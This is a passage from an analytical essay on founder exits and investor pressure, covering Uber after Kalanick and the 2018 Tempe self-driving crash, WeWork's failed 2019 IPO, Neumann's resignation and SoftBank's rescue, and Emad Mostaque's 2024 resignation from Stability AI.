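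### What changed at Uber, and the Tempe crash

By the time it went public, Uber had done most of what the five investors asked for in June 2017. It had a new chief executive, an independent chairperson and a chief financial officer, and had also hired a chief compliance officer. In February 2018 it settled with Waymo, paying in shares and agreeing to work with Waymo to keep Waymo's trade secrets out of Uber's vehicles. Uber described all this in a document meant to sell shares, so its claims to have reformed its culture deserve some caution, but the appointments and the settlement are matters of fact.

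A fatal accident soon raised doubts about how far the reforms had reached. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its findings in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system whenever the software was driving, and the employee was looking at her phone.

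The safety board found that the probable cause was her inattention. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture in the self-driving unit, which had no safety division and no manager devoted to assessing risk. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one in the autumn of 2017.

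Some of these weaknesses probably dated from Kalanick's time, since he had started the self-driving programme and called it "existential" for Uber. But he had left nine months before Herzberg died, and Uber cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one after his departure. The crash is therefore good evidence that replacing a chief executive does not quickly make a dangerous project safe. It does not show whether the test cars became safer or more dangerous under Khosrowshahi, which would require comparable safety records from before and after he took over.

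The investors who removed Kalanick also probably weren't trying to make the cars safer. None of their specific demands in June concerned road testing. Benchmark's complaint discussed the self-driving unit at length, but only in connection with stolen files and the legal and reputational risks they created for Uber. In April 2019, thirteen months after the crash and before the safety board's final report, SoftBank, Toyota and the car-parts maker DENSO agreed to invest $1.0 billion in the unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. They may have been satisfied with the changes Uber made after the crash, but Herzberg's death did not prevent Uber from raising money for the unit.

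## WeWork, 2019: the failed share offering and Adam Neumann's resignation

Adam Neumann held a majority of shareholder votes, which Kalanick had lacked. He could remove directors who opposed him, and WeWork's backers, including Benchmark and SoftBank, had accepted this. He still resigned on 24 September 2019, less than six weeks after WeWork published the prospectus for its IPO.

### Why WeWork needed the offering

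WeWork leased office space for long periods, renovated it and rented it out for short ones. Most customers could leave with as little as one month's notice, Bisnow reported, but WeWork would still owe its landlords rent. It was also losing money while demand was strong. In the first half of 2019 it had a net loss of over $900 million on revenue of $1.54 billion, according to CTech's *Wework Submits IPO Prospectus* (2019).

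Sherman (2019), in *3 Ways WeWork Board Members Can Pressure CEO Adam Neumann*, pointed out that WeWork's cash grew by $845 million in those six months only because it raised $3.4 billion. It therefore used about $2.6 billion, or $430 million a month. Sherman added that without the new financing WeWork would have had no cash left by the end of June, so it had no more than $3.4 billion then. At the same rate of spending, that would have lasted eight months at most, until February 2020. SoftBank was not due to buy more shares until April.

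Even that estimate was too optimistic. *Corporate Adolescence*, a study of WeWork by two law professors (Langevoort and Sale, 2021), reports that the company had only a few weeks of funds left when its board met in October. WeWork must have been spending faster than in the first half of the year, or have been unable to use all of its cash.

The IPO was supposed to solve this problem. On 13 August a group of banks committed up to $6.0 billion to The We Company, as WeWork's parent was then called. WeWork would get the money only if it went public before the end of 2019 and raised at least $3.0 billion in the offering. A failed IPO would therefore cost it $9 billion or more in expected funding.

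Little of the banks' $6.0 billion would have arrived as cash in 2019. The We Company said $2.0 billion was for letters of credit, in which banks guarantee a company's payments to others. The remaining $4.0 billion was a loan in three stages, and WeWork could not have drawn the last $3.0 billion until it had produced accounts for the middle and end of 2020. The terms of its existing bonds would also have restricted those later stages. In the short run, WeWork mainly needed the money from selling shares.

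### What the August prospectus revealed

Neumann held about 113.5 million high-vote shares, according to CTech's *WeWork's Prospectus*. Fortune (2019) reported that SoftBank owned 114 million shares, but these carried one vote each and Neumann's carried 20, so he had about 20 times as many votes. The We Company warned buyers in its prospectus that he would control "the election and removal of our board of directors" and, through the board, the choice of executives.

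This control was meant to last. The high-vote shares would keep their extra votes until those held by Neumann and certain people he could transfer them to made up less than 5% of all shares. An owner with 20 votes per share loses his majority at about 4.8% if every other share has one vote, so the limit would hardly have restricted him. He could also leave the shares to people of his choice, and The We Company disclosed that some of these heirs would keep the extra votes.

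If Neumann died or became permanently disabled within ten years of the IPO, his wife, Rebekah Neumann, a co-founder and WeWork's chief brand and impact officer, would form the committee to select a new chief executive, CNN (2019) reported. If the couple did not give at least $1 billion to charity within ten years, each high-vote share would fall from 20 votes to ten. Neumann would probably still have a majority of the votes.

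The prospectus also disclosed Neumann's business dealings with WeWork:

- WeWork rented property from landlords in which he had, or had once had, a significant stake.
- WeWork had lent him money to exercise stock options early. Langevoort and Sale put the loan at $360 million and note that it would have been illegal at a public company. He repaid it by surrendering shares.
- Three banks had given him a personal credit line of up to $500 million, of which he had drawn about $380 million by the end of July. All three were affiliates of banks arranging the IPO.
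- A company he controlled had transferred rights to the word "we" to WeWork in July, in return for partnership interests worth about $5.9 million.

The trademark deal was far smaller than the loans, but it drew a lot of ridicule. It angered even some existing private investors, who had not known about it.

Other directors had their own dealings with WeWork. It employed the daughter of Bruce Dunlevie, who sat on the board for Benchmark, and the son of John Zhao, who headed the Chinese investment firm Hony Capital. Steven Langman's firm, Rhône Group, ran a property fund jointly with WeWork, and in April 2019 the board awarded him 454,546 WeWork shares. The We Company expected to pay about $728 million in rent to landlords in which that fund or related ones had an interest. Langevoort and Sale argue that directors in this position had little reason to examine Neumann's conflicts of interest,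 because he or their colleagues might then examine theirs.

Their argument is plausible, but at least one director, Dunlevie, objected to Neumann's voting power. When Neumann earlier restructured the stock to give each of his shares ten votes, Dunlevie warned the board that absolute power corrupts, according to Fortune (2019). The directors then approved the change unanimously. Benchmark similarly consented to Kalanick's three extra board seats at Uber and tried to cancel them a year later.

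### How Neumann's voting power fell

SoftBank invested in WeWork in January 2019 at a valuation of $47 billion. Langevoort and Sale cite a Financial Times report that banks competing to run the IPO had suggested higher figures, up to $96 billion at Goldman Sachs and $104 billion at Morgan Stanley. Prospective buyers offered far less after they saw the prospectus, and WeWork tried to win them over by reducing Neumann's power.

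WeWork first reversed the trademark transaction at Neumann's direction, according to an amended filing that Ali (2019) reported on 4 September in *Amended S-1 Filing Shows Adam Neumann Returned $5.9 Million*. WeWork also added a woman to its all-male board. Neumann chose her without consulting the other directors, who complained about it at a meeting he did not attend.

*WeWork's Latest Idea to Save Its Troubled IPO* (Davis, Tan and Natarajan, 2019) reported that by 11 September WeWork's likely value had fallen as low as $15 billion and that both lead banks, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, had doubts about going ahead. On 13 September WeWork cut the votes on each high-vote share from 20 to ten. It also let the board remove Neumann and choose his successor, according to Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019). His shares would fall to one vote each if he died or became incapacitated,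 and WeWork promised to appoint a lead independent director by the end of the year.

Neumann agreed to a second cut in his votes per share, to three, when he resigned on 24 September. The table shows how each cut would have affected his voting power if he owned 25% of WeWork and everyone else's shares carried one vote. Reuters' sources said he owned about a quarter; WeWork had not disclosed the figure.

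| Date in 2019 | Votes per high-vote share | Ownership needed for a majority | Neumann's voting power at 25% ownership | Valuation of WeWork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 20 | more than 4.8% | 87% | $47 billion, in January's funding round |
| 13 September | 10 | more than 9.1% | 77% | as low as $15 billion |
| 24 September | 3 | more than 25% | 50% | as low as $10 billion |

The first cut, to ten votes per share, changed very little. A founder with 77% of the votes wins the same shareholder votes as one with 87%. Other people also held high-vote shares, but their high-vote shares would have had to make up more than 19% of the company to end Neumann's majority. The Associated Press (2019) reported that he would still control a majority. The board's new power to remove him was also of limited use, since he could replace the directors before or after they used it.

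The second cut put his voting majority in doubt. According to Fortune (2019), the three-vote rule was to apply after an IPO, and selling new shares would have reduced his percentage further. To raise $3 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, WeWork would have had to sell 30% of the company, compared with about 6% at $47 billion. Neumann's 25% stake would then have shrunk to 17.5%, giving him 39% of the votes, compared with 68% if he had kept ten votes per share.

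Accounts differ on whether Neumann gave up control on 24 September. *WeWork's Neumann voted to oust himself as CEO after failed IPO* (Franklin, Sen and Koh, Reuters, 2019) reports that he gave up majority control, while Langevoort and Sale write that he initially gave up his title but kept voting control. With about a quarter of the shares and three votes per share, he had so close to half the votes that either account could be right. He remained by far the most powerful shareholder. Assuming SoftBank, Benchmark and JPMorgan had one vote per share, he had about twice as many votes as all three together.

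### From the paused offering to the resignation

On Monday 16 September two of Neumann's senior deputies, Artie Minson and Jen Berrent, met at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Brown and Farrell (2021) report in *Behind the fallout from WeWork's troubled IPO*, an extract from their book *The Cult of We*, that both deputies had lost faith in Neumann. Minson and Berrent knew that the Wall Street Journal was preparing an article about his erratic leadership, and feared that it might appear while he was presenting WeWork to prospective shareholders. Berrent also worried that his unscripted remarks to investors could lead to lawsuits.

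They agreed with two JPMorgan bankers, Mary Callahan Erdoes and Noah Wintroub, that Neumann had to postpone the IPO. When Neumann arrived, he was angry that they had met without him and insisted on showing them a promotional video he had filmed the day before, which made matters worse. Erdoes then suggested that WeWork might be better off with another chief executive, because many potential investors did not want Neumann in the job. Neumann ran to the office of Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, who agreed with her.

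Goldman's bankers had told Neumann that day that the IPO could still go ahead at some price. But two sources told Franklin and colleagues it had become clear that WeWork would not raise even $3 billion. With a smaller sale, it would have lost the bank loan as well. SoftBank was also urging Neumann to wait. He agreed to pause the offering for a month or two and stayed on as chief executive.

The Journal published its profile of Neumann two days later. It covered his marijuana use on transatlantic flights and his ambitions to live forever, become a trillionaire and be "president of the world", according to Fortune's *The Remarkable Rise—and Epic Fall—of WeWork's Charismatic, Controversial Founder Adam Neumann* (2019). In the profile, which The Lowdown Blog reposted as *How CEO Qualities That Propelled WeWork Later Sabotaged the Company's Success* (2019), Dick Costolo, a former chief executive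 of Twitter, also criticized Neumann's financial dealings. The prospect of the article had contributed to the pause, and its publication probably made it harder for SoftBank and the other directors to keep defending him.

SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had been Neumann's most important supporter. He had put more than $10 billion into WeWork and encouraged Neumann to expand faster. In October 2018 the two men had agreed informally on another $16 billion. Some investors in SoftBank's $100 billion technology fund, the Vision Fund, were uneasy about the size of the investment, and Son reduced it to $2 billion.

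By September 2019 Son was trying to raise a second fund of more than $100 billion, and WeWork's collapse in value threatened his reputation with potential investors. Shares of Uber, another large SoftBank holding, had also dropped nearly 30% since its IPO. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that had invested heavily in the first Vision Fund, was watching WeWork closely and wanted more say over how a second fund would spend its money. According to Langevoort and Sale, investors and the heads of other SoftBank-backed companies urged Son to act against Neumann. Some of the pressure on Neumann therefore came from people with no direct stake in WeWork.

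SoftBank's plan to remove Neumann became public on Sunday 22 September. BloombergQuint reported that Dunlevie and Zhao supported Son. The next day Tan, McBride and Davis (2019) reported in *WeWork Board Members Want to Kick Founder Adam Neumann Out* that the directors' effort included a proposal to make him non-executive chairman, a post without day-to-day authority. One source told Reuters that the directors' message to him was, in substance, "this IPO has gotten distracted by you."

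Langevoort and Sale write that Dimon finally told Neumann to choose between the IPO and his job. Dimon had no seat on WeWork's board, but JPMorgan, which he ran, was a lead bank on the IPO, a WeWork shareholder and one of Neumann's personal lenders.

Neumann gave in by Tuesday. The seven directors held a conference call whose outcome everyone knew in advance, and he voted for his own removal as chief executive. He became non-executive chairman, and Minson and Sebastian Gunningham, WeWork's vice chairman, took over as joint chief executives. Rebekah Neumann gave up her role in the business. In the announcement from WeWork (2019), Neumann said the scrutiny of him had become "a significant distraction", and Dunlevie praised his achievements.

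### Why he did not replace the board

Neumann could have replaced the directors. Brown and Farrell write that his votes gave him "full discretion" over whether to leave or fight. But new directors could not have supplied the money WeWork needed. Public investors did not want him as chief executive, the banks would lend only after a successful IPO, and the one investor known to invest that much was leading the effort against him. Langevoort and Sale conclude that if he had stayed, there would have been no IPO and no cash, and his shares would have become worthless.

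Neumann's quarter of WeWork was worth almost $12 billion at a valuation of $47 billion, and $2.5 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. By resigning as chief executive he might preserve much of that $2.5 billion, and he kept his shares and the chairmanship. WeWork was also likely to run out of money before a long fight over its board ended, whereas Uber probably had well over a year of cash when Kalanick resigned.

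Neumann's personal debts gave the banks another possible means of pressure. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor, told Sherman that Neumann's opponents could get the banks to demand immediate repayment of the $380 million he had borrowed. He also suggested that the board could threaten to recover past pay. But Sonnenfeld was an outsider speaking on the morning of the resignation, and Brown and Farrell mention neither threat in their account of the decisive meetings at JPMorgan. Leverage over WeWork's financing explains the outcome well enough without them.

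Losing his own executives also mattered. Minson and Berrent had defended Neumann for years, and a new board would have needed people like them to run the company and deal with the banks. A person close to Neumann told Reuters that he resigned because he had become convinced the change was in WeWork's interest. This may be true, but most of his fortune was in WeWork shares, so he also stood to gain from whatever helped the company.

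### What public buyers did and what investors did

The fund managers and others who declined to buy shares in the IPO did more to bring Neumann down than any director. They had no votes or board seats and did not need to coordinate. They only had to value WeWork at a third or less of its January valuation of $47 billion. Neumann made his early September concessions to win them over, before SoftBank moved against him. If they had been willing to buy at close to the January valuation, he would very probably have taken WeWork public with a secure voting majority.

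Neumann's control was one reason buyers were reluctant. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), WeWork acknowledged in its September filing that its share structure could lower the price of ordinary shares, partly because indices such as the S&P 500 excluded companies with such structures. Buyers also doubted that WeWork could make a profit, and replacing Neumann did not settle that doubt. On 30 September, six days after he resigned, his successors withdrew the offering. They said they wanted to concentrate on the core business. Fortune (2019) judged an IPO unlikely before the end of the year, the deadline for the bank loan.

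After prospective buyers refused WeWork's shares, its existing investors pushed Neumann to resign. Without SoftBank and the directors, he might have remained chief executive of a company that was running out of money. They had done little to restrain him before. Dunlevie, Langman and another director, Mark Schwartz, had urged him to commit to an IPO, partly because they expected public shareholders to keep him in check. The fund manager T. Rowe Price complained to the board about his conduct, then sold as many shares as it could when SoftBank offered to buy. By giving an unhappy investor a way out, SoftBank reduced the pressure on Neumann to change.

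David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, argued in January 2020 that the process had worked because investors' scrutiny before an IPO makes a private company's valuation more realistic. Langevoort and Sale reply that Goldman and the other banks had financed WeWork round after round when they could have demanded better information, and changed course only after public investors rejected the prospectus. Solomon is right that investors' refusal to buy the shares stopped Neumann, but it did so only because WeWork needed their money that autumn. By then the company was so close to collapse that it had to accept a rescue from SoftBank in October.

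## WeWork, 2019–2021: the SoftBank rescue and the cost of Neumann's exit

Neumann was chairman and held close to half of the shareholder votes, so he could still obstruct any rescue that needed shareholders' approval. With only weeks of cash left, WeWork had little time to argue with him.

On 12 October 2019 the board asked two directors, Dunlevie of Benchmark and Lewis Frankfort, to form a special committee and compare the options. The committee had two main proposals to consider, according to *In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020), an opinion by the head of the Delaware Court of Chancery. JPMorgan was arranging a debt package, and SoftBank was offering debt, money for new shares, and cash for existing shareholders who wanted to sell.

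Borrowing through JPMorgan would probably have let shareholders keep more of the company and Neumann keep his votes. But WeWork would have had to pay interest while it was losing money. Its loss in 2019 was $3.7 billion before tax, according to a filing by BowX, the listed shell company that later merged with it. SoftBank's plan put less strain on WeWork's finances but would give SoftBank about 80% of the company. The plan also suited investors who wanted to get out, and Benchmark was one of the shareholders that could sell. The board had nevertheless found that neither committee member had a material conflict of interest.

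### What SoftBank offered

WeWork accepted SoftBank's plan on 22 October. The WeWork announcement listed three main parts:

- $1.5 billion for new shares at $11.60 each, which SoftBank had previously been due to pay in April 2020;
- $5.05 billion of debt, made up of $1.1 billion in secured notes, $2.2 billion in unsecured notes and $1.75 billion in letters of credit;
- a tender offer of up to $3 billion for existing shares, at $19.19 each.

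The first part gave WeWork its cash about six months early but left every shareholder except SoftBank with a much smaller percentage of the company. SoftBank had probably agreed to pay $110 per share for the April instalment, since BowX's filing shows that WeWork could still issue 13.6 million shares at that price, worth exactly $1.5 billion. At $11.60, SoftBank got 129 million shares for the same money, more than nine times as many.

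The tender offer made up for some of this. SoftBank offered WeWork's existing holders 65% more per share than it paid the company for new shares, even though the new shares were preferred stock, which is normally worth more than common stock. At Uber, it had paid existing holders 32% less than it paid the company. One likely reason for the higher price at WeWork is that the $1.5 billion deal needed approval from shareholders, who were more likely to give it if they could sell some of their shares at a good price.

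### Neumann's terms

CNBC, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, reported that SoftBank had offered Neumann $1.7 billion to leave. SoftBank would buy up to $970 million of his stock, pay him $185 million as a consultant and extend $500 million of credit so that he could pay off his existing loans. Because he would have to repay the credit, the offer was worth about $1.2 billion, most of it for shares he already owned.

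In return, Neumann left the board and became a nonvoting observer. He also signed a proxy that let the board vote his founder shares. SoftBank and its Vision Fund could name five of the ten directors, including the executive chairman, Marcelo Claure.

The proxy mattered because dilution alone might not have ended Neumann's control. His founder shares came to 14.1% of WeWork's equity, counting all the shares it might have to issue. If everyone else's shares carried one vote each, his would have had 62% of the votes at ten votes per share. At the three votes per share he had accepted in September, they would have had 33%, still enough to make him a difficult opponent.

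SoftBank stressed that it would not have a majority of shareholder or board votes, so WeWork would not be its subsidiary. This probably helped SoftBank keep WeWork's debts and $40 billion of future lease payments off its accounts. It also explains why Neumann's votes went to the board instead of directly to SoftBank. Bouchard nevertheless described the deal as a transfer of control from Neumann to SoftBank and the Vision Fund.

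The 2019 terms allowed Neumann to name directors again once he had cleared his debts to SoftBank, according to WeWork's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), prepared for its annual shareholder meeting.

### What staff lost

Many employees had stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, usually the shares' estimated value on the day of the grant. Options are worth exercising only if the shares are worth more than that price. Benjamin Dunham, later WeWork's chief financial officer, received options at $46.43 per share in March 2019 and at $2.55 in February 2020. WeWork adjusted both prices for its 2021 merger; the originals were about $38 and $2. The estimated value of an ordinary share had therefore fallen by about 95% in eleven months.

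Dunham's March 2019 options were worthless even at the $19.19 a share that SoftBank offered. Long-serving employees whose older options had lower exercise prices could still make money from the tender offer, but many recent recruits could not. WeWork seems to have helped some of them. Another executive, Anthony Yazbeck, had five sets of options granted between 2016 and March 2019, all with an exercise price of $4.99, which suggests that WeWork had lowered the price on at least the later ones.

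Fortune (2019) reported that employees learned of Neumann's terms while managers were considering thousands of dismissals, and that dozens of employees complained to Bloomberg or in messages to colleagues. Thousands did lose their jobs. WeWork would have had to cut costs whatever it paid Neumann, and the pandemic soon became another reason to do so. But his $185 million fee would have covered a year's pay for about 2,600 employees, at the median of $72,029 that WeWork reported for 2021.

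### Whether SoftBank should have paid him

The best argument for paying Neumann is that a delay could have cost far more, since even a short fight over his votes might have pushed WeWork into bankruptcy and wiped out SoftBank's existing investment. In return, SoftBank got his signature on the rescue agreement and the proxy over his shares. Most of the money also came through an offer open to other shareholders at the same price, and only the fee and the credit were specific to him.

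Neumann's threat to block a rescue was not very credible on its own, since he stood to lose most of his fortune if WeWork collapsed. It was stronger only because JPMorgan was offering an alternative, so he could oppose SoftBank without necessarily sinking the company. Neumann had helped cause the crisis, yet his supervoting shares got him special terms for leaving. Other founders could reasonably conclude that such shares are worth having even if they themselves fail.

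SoftBank was right to pay something for a quick handover because WeWork had so little time. The $185 million consulting fee is much harder to defend than the share purchase. WeWork had just decided it was better off without Neumann in charge, so his advice can hardly have been worth that much. Later reports described the fee as payment for a promise not to compete with WeWork, which is more sensible to buy from a departing founder, but the price still looks very high.

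### SoftBank withdraws the tender offer

SoftBank completed the $1.5 billion share purchase and opened the tender offer in November 2019. The offer had several conditions, including a share exchange in which WeWork would acquire the Vision Fund's stake in ChinaCo, WeWork's Chinese business. ChinaCo's minority investors had to take part or waive certain rights, and SoftBank had promised to use "reasonable best efforts" to complete the exchange.

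On 1 April 2020 SoftBank cancelled the offer, saying this and other conditions had not been met. It also cited civil and criminal investigations that could create large liabilities, according to Axios' *WeWork board sues SoftBank* (2020). The special committee sued SoftBank and the Vision Fund on WeWork's behalf on 7 April, and Neumann filed his own suit on 4 May. The committee said SoftBank had known about the investigations. It also alleged that Son regretted the investment, and that SoftBank had undermined the ChinaCo exchange by pursuing a different deal and pressing minority investors not to waive their rights.

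If the committee was right, SoftBank deliberately caused the failure it then used as an excuse. No court ever ruled on the claim. SoftBank did have a motive, because the pandemic was emptying offices and $19.19 per share now looked far too high.

SoftBank also had much less need of the other shareholders by then. Its combined stake with the Vision Fund had risen from 27.1% of WeWork's equity before the rescue to 52.3% by March 2020. Neumann had already handed over his votes, so he could no longer use them to make SoftBank pay and had only a claim under the contract.

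WeWork's board then tried to stop its own committee's lawsuit. On 29 May it voted 6–2 to appoint two temporary directors to decide whether the committee had the authority to sue. In July, on their instructions, WeWork asked the court to let it drop the case. The request failed, and the suit went ahead.

SoftBank argued that WeWork could not sue over the tender offer because the $3 billion would have gone to shareholders, not the company. Bouchard rejected this in December 2020. He wrote that WeWork had signed the contract and could enforce it, and that it had bargained for a SoftBank investment of about $9.5 billion, not $6.5 billion. He dismissed the claim that SoftBank had breached its fiduciary duties but allowed WeWork's and Neumann's contract claims to proceed.

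### What SoftBank finally paid

The parties settled on 26 February 2021, less than a week before the trial was due to start. SoftBank (2021) called the terms confidential, but WeWork later had to disclose many of them to its shareholders. The table compares the settlement terms with the original promises. The figures for the loan and the fees come partly from press reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *SoftBank settles WeWork lawsuit, leaving embattled co-founder with windfall* (2021).

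| | Promised in October 2019 | Provided by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in WeWork | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Debt for WeWork | $5.05 billion | Made available, with the last $1.1 billion offered in June 2020 |
| Shares bought from Neumann's side | up to $970 million | $578.4 million |
| Shares bought from other holders | about $2.0 billion, if Neumann sold the full $970 million | $921.6 million |
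| Neumann's fee | $185 million | Part of it before the settlement, then about $50 million more |
| Neumann's legal costs | nothing | about $50 million |
| Credit for Neumann | $500 million | A $430 million loan, extended by five years |

SoftBank bought $1.5 billion of existing shares, half of what it had originally offered to buy. The price per share was the same as in 2019, but WeWork's later documents list it as $23.23 because they adjust for the merger. Neumann's side sold through WE Holdings, a company he managed. The Los Angeles Times put his own share sale at roughly $480 million, and other members of WE Holdings may account for the difference.

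It is unclear how much of the $185 million fee Neumann received. Ali (2020) reported in *Adam Neumann Has Not Received His Total Exit Package Fee* that he had been paid only part of it and that some of the rest depended on the share purchase. WeWork disclosed a $105.6 million settlement payment to him, which roughly matches press reports of $50 million toward the fee and $50 million for legal costs.

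The settlement also benefited Neumann by lowering the thresholds that WeWork's value had to pass before his partnership interests paid out. Bloomberg Law's *Neumann's WeWork Payday Grows With $245 Million in Stock* (2021) valued the resulting award at more than $245 million if WeWork went public.

Fortune (2021) reported that in an interview that November, Neumann said it was "completely false" that he had profited while WeWork declined. He had a point about his overall wealth, since his stake was worth far less than in January 2019, but the settlement was very generous to him. WeWork calculated that SoftBank had paid WE Holdings nearly four times the fair value of its shares, an excess of $428.3 million. Other shareholders who sold to SoftBank got the same price, but employees with worthless options and shareholders who kept their shares did not benefit from it.

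SoftBank did end Neumann's control more completely. WeWork moved to one vote per share, and he lost his right to name future directors. The proxy also ended, so he could vote his remaining shares again. After a year, he could attend board meetings as a non-voting observer or send a representative, though SoftBank could require him to send a representative instead of attending himself.

### Bankruptcy and Neumann's attempt to return

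WeWork finally went public in October 2021 by merging with BowX. The deal valued its shares at about $6.55 billion and brought in about $1.3 billion in cash. Fortune (2021) reported that Neumann still owned about 11% of the company.

Replacing Neumann did not free WeWork from its long-term leases. The company lost $3.8 billion before tax in 2020 and ended the year owing $37.1 billion in future lease payments. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. The pandemic and the shift to working from home make it impossible to say how much of this Neumann caused, but he led the company when it took on many of those leases.

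Neumann then tried to buy WeWork back. A New Jersey bankruptcy judge rejected his bid in May 2024, and a group led by SoftBank and a software company took over WeWork under a $450 million plan, according to Fortune (2024). Neumann said the plan appeared "unrealistic and unlikely to succeed".

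## Stability AI, 2023–2024: an AI founder who resigned while holding the votes

Emad Mostaque owned a larger part of his company than Kalanick or Neumann did of theirs. He co-founded Stability AI in London in 2019. In August 2022 it released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions and that people could download and run themselves. Within about four months of investing, one of the company's main investors wanted a new chief executive. Mostaque stayed for another 14 months and resigned in March 2024, when he still held a majority of the votes.

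### The 2022 investment

Coatue Management, a New York hedge fund that also backs startups, wrote to Mostaque about ten days after Stable Diffusion's first release. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, report that Coatue made him an offer within another ten days. The fund agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley firm, joined to co-lead the round, and by the time it closed on 19 September, Stability AI had raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million weeks earlier.

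The investors did look at revenue figures, talk to customers, read the company's computing contract with Amazon and commission a background check on Mostaque. But Woo and Victor report in *Stability AI CEO, After Ruffling Feathers of Researchers, Discussed $1 Billion* that he had other suitors and was soon telling investors he wanted another $1 billion.

The investors got little formal power. Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, joined the board, and Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed could attend its meetings as an observer. If the valuations included the new money, Coatue's $50 million bought about 10% of the company, and the other $51 million bought between 5% and 10%, depending on the valuation.

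### What Mostaque controlled

According to Bloomberg (2024), Stability AI's filings showed that Mostaque owned at least 75% of the shares, and he remained the controlling shareholder after he resigned as chief executive. British companies must publicly name anyone with significant control over them, and they report that person's holding as a broad band. Mostaque did not need supervoting shares, because under British law a simple majority of votes is enough to remove a director and 75% is normally enough to rewrite a company's constitution.

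Mostaque himself told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had a majority of the votes and control of the board, and that there was no mechanism for removing him. He wrote much the same on X when he left, as Gülen (2024) reported in *Emad Mostaque, Stability AI CEO resigns*. The filings support his claim about the shares, but they do not show whether Coatue or Lightspeed could veto particular decisions. Coatue evidently had no right to dismiss him, since it had to ask him to resign.

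Stability AI co-founder Cyrus Hodes sued Mostaque and the company in 2023, alleging that Mostaque had deceived him into selling a 15% stake for $100 (Fortune, 2023). Mostaque and the company disputed this. Even without those shares, Mostaque would have owned more than half of the company.

### How the investors turned against him

At first Coatue tried to help. David Cahn, one of its partners, assisted with day-to-day operations in late 2022 and worked on the business strategy, but he left for another firm at the end of January 2023. By then Viswanath had told the company it should hire a new chief executive, though Mathews and Garfinkle could not find out exactly why. Former employees described a company with no structure and no settled way of making money, and in December 2022 staff could not find Mostaque when investors wanted to speak to him. He said he has Asperger's and takes a few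 days "off the grid" each quarter.

The investors also wanted Mostaque to raise more money. Stability AI met several funds about a large new round, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, but none invested. A former employee recalled Mostaque promising for weeks that the confidential files for prospective investors were nearly ready. Mostaque replied that he had never begun a formal fundraising process. In June 2023 Forbes published allegations that he had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. Lightspeed told the company's leaders that it was surprised by how little cash the company had, and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before.

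That autumn both firms left the boardroom. Gupta gave up his observer role, reportedly over the company's direction. The immediate cause of Viswanath's departure on 5 October was a conflict of interest, because the chipmaker Intel was about to invest in Stability and Coatue owned a significant stake in Intel's rival AMD. Intel's investment thus helped to remove Mostaque's most determined critic from the board. The remaining directors were Mostaque, two of his executives and Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor.

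On 24 October Coatue wrote to the company's management calling for Mostaque to resign and for talks about a sale. *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reports that Coatue blamed his leadership for the loss of several senior managers and for the company's weak finances. Coatue also asked how much he and other top executives, including his wife, Zehra Qureshi, were being paid, and wanted non-executive directors to approve future bonuses. Mostaque said the board had always approved such payments.

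Bergen and Metz revealed the letter on 29 November. Mostaque kept his job for almost four months after Coatue's demand became public, whereas at Uber the mere threat of publicity had helped produce a resignation within hours. Stability AI sounded out possible buyers, including the AI companies Cohere and Jasper, although a spokesperson insisted that it was not trying to sell. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, which summarises a Forbes investigation, reports that Mostaque used his majority to resist a sale.

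### Computing bills and cash

Forbes obtained an internal forecast from October 2023 that projected costs of $153 million and revenue of $11 million for the year. Computing would cost $99 million, nine times the revenue, and staff the other $54 million. The company had less than $4 million in cash. Bergen and Metz's sources said it spent roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll, so $4 million would have lasted about two weeks.

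Stability AI kept operating partly by not paying its suppliers. According to Data Center Dynamics, managers recorded in the same forecast that the company had underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay $7 million for August on time. The company also owed $1 million to Google and $600,000 to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

Intel's investment gave Mostaque some time. Bergen and Metz describe it as a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, of just under $50 million, but Forbes reported that Intel had put in only $20 million. At $8 million a month, the larger sum would have lasted about six months and the smaller about two and a half. Going by the figures in Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a summary of British company records, Stability had about £3.3 million (roughly $4 million) in the bank at the end of 2023. This suggests that the money did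 not last long or did not all arrive.

The gap between costs and revenue had narrowed by February 2024, when a forecast, apparently for a single month, put revenue at $5.4 million and costs at $8 million. But the company had a large backlog of unpaid bills.

### The resignation

On 20 March 2024 reporters revealed that Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, three of Stable Diffusion's original developers, had left Stability AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024). Others had left earlier, for various reasons. Ed Newton-Rex, who led work on the company's audio model, resigned in 2023 because he objected to its approach to copyright.

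Two days after the reports about the three developers, Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board. Stability AI announced that he was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI", meaning AI that a few large companies do not control. Two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, became interim joint chief executives. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) noted that Mostaque called the decision his own and said he would work on the concentration of power in AI. He said he would keep his shares but hand voting control to other directors.

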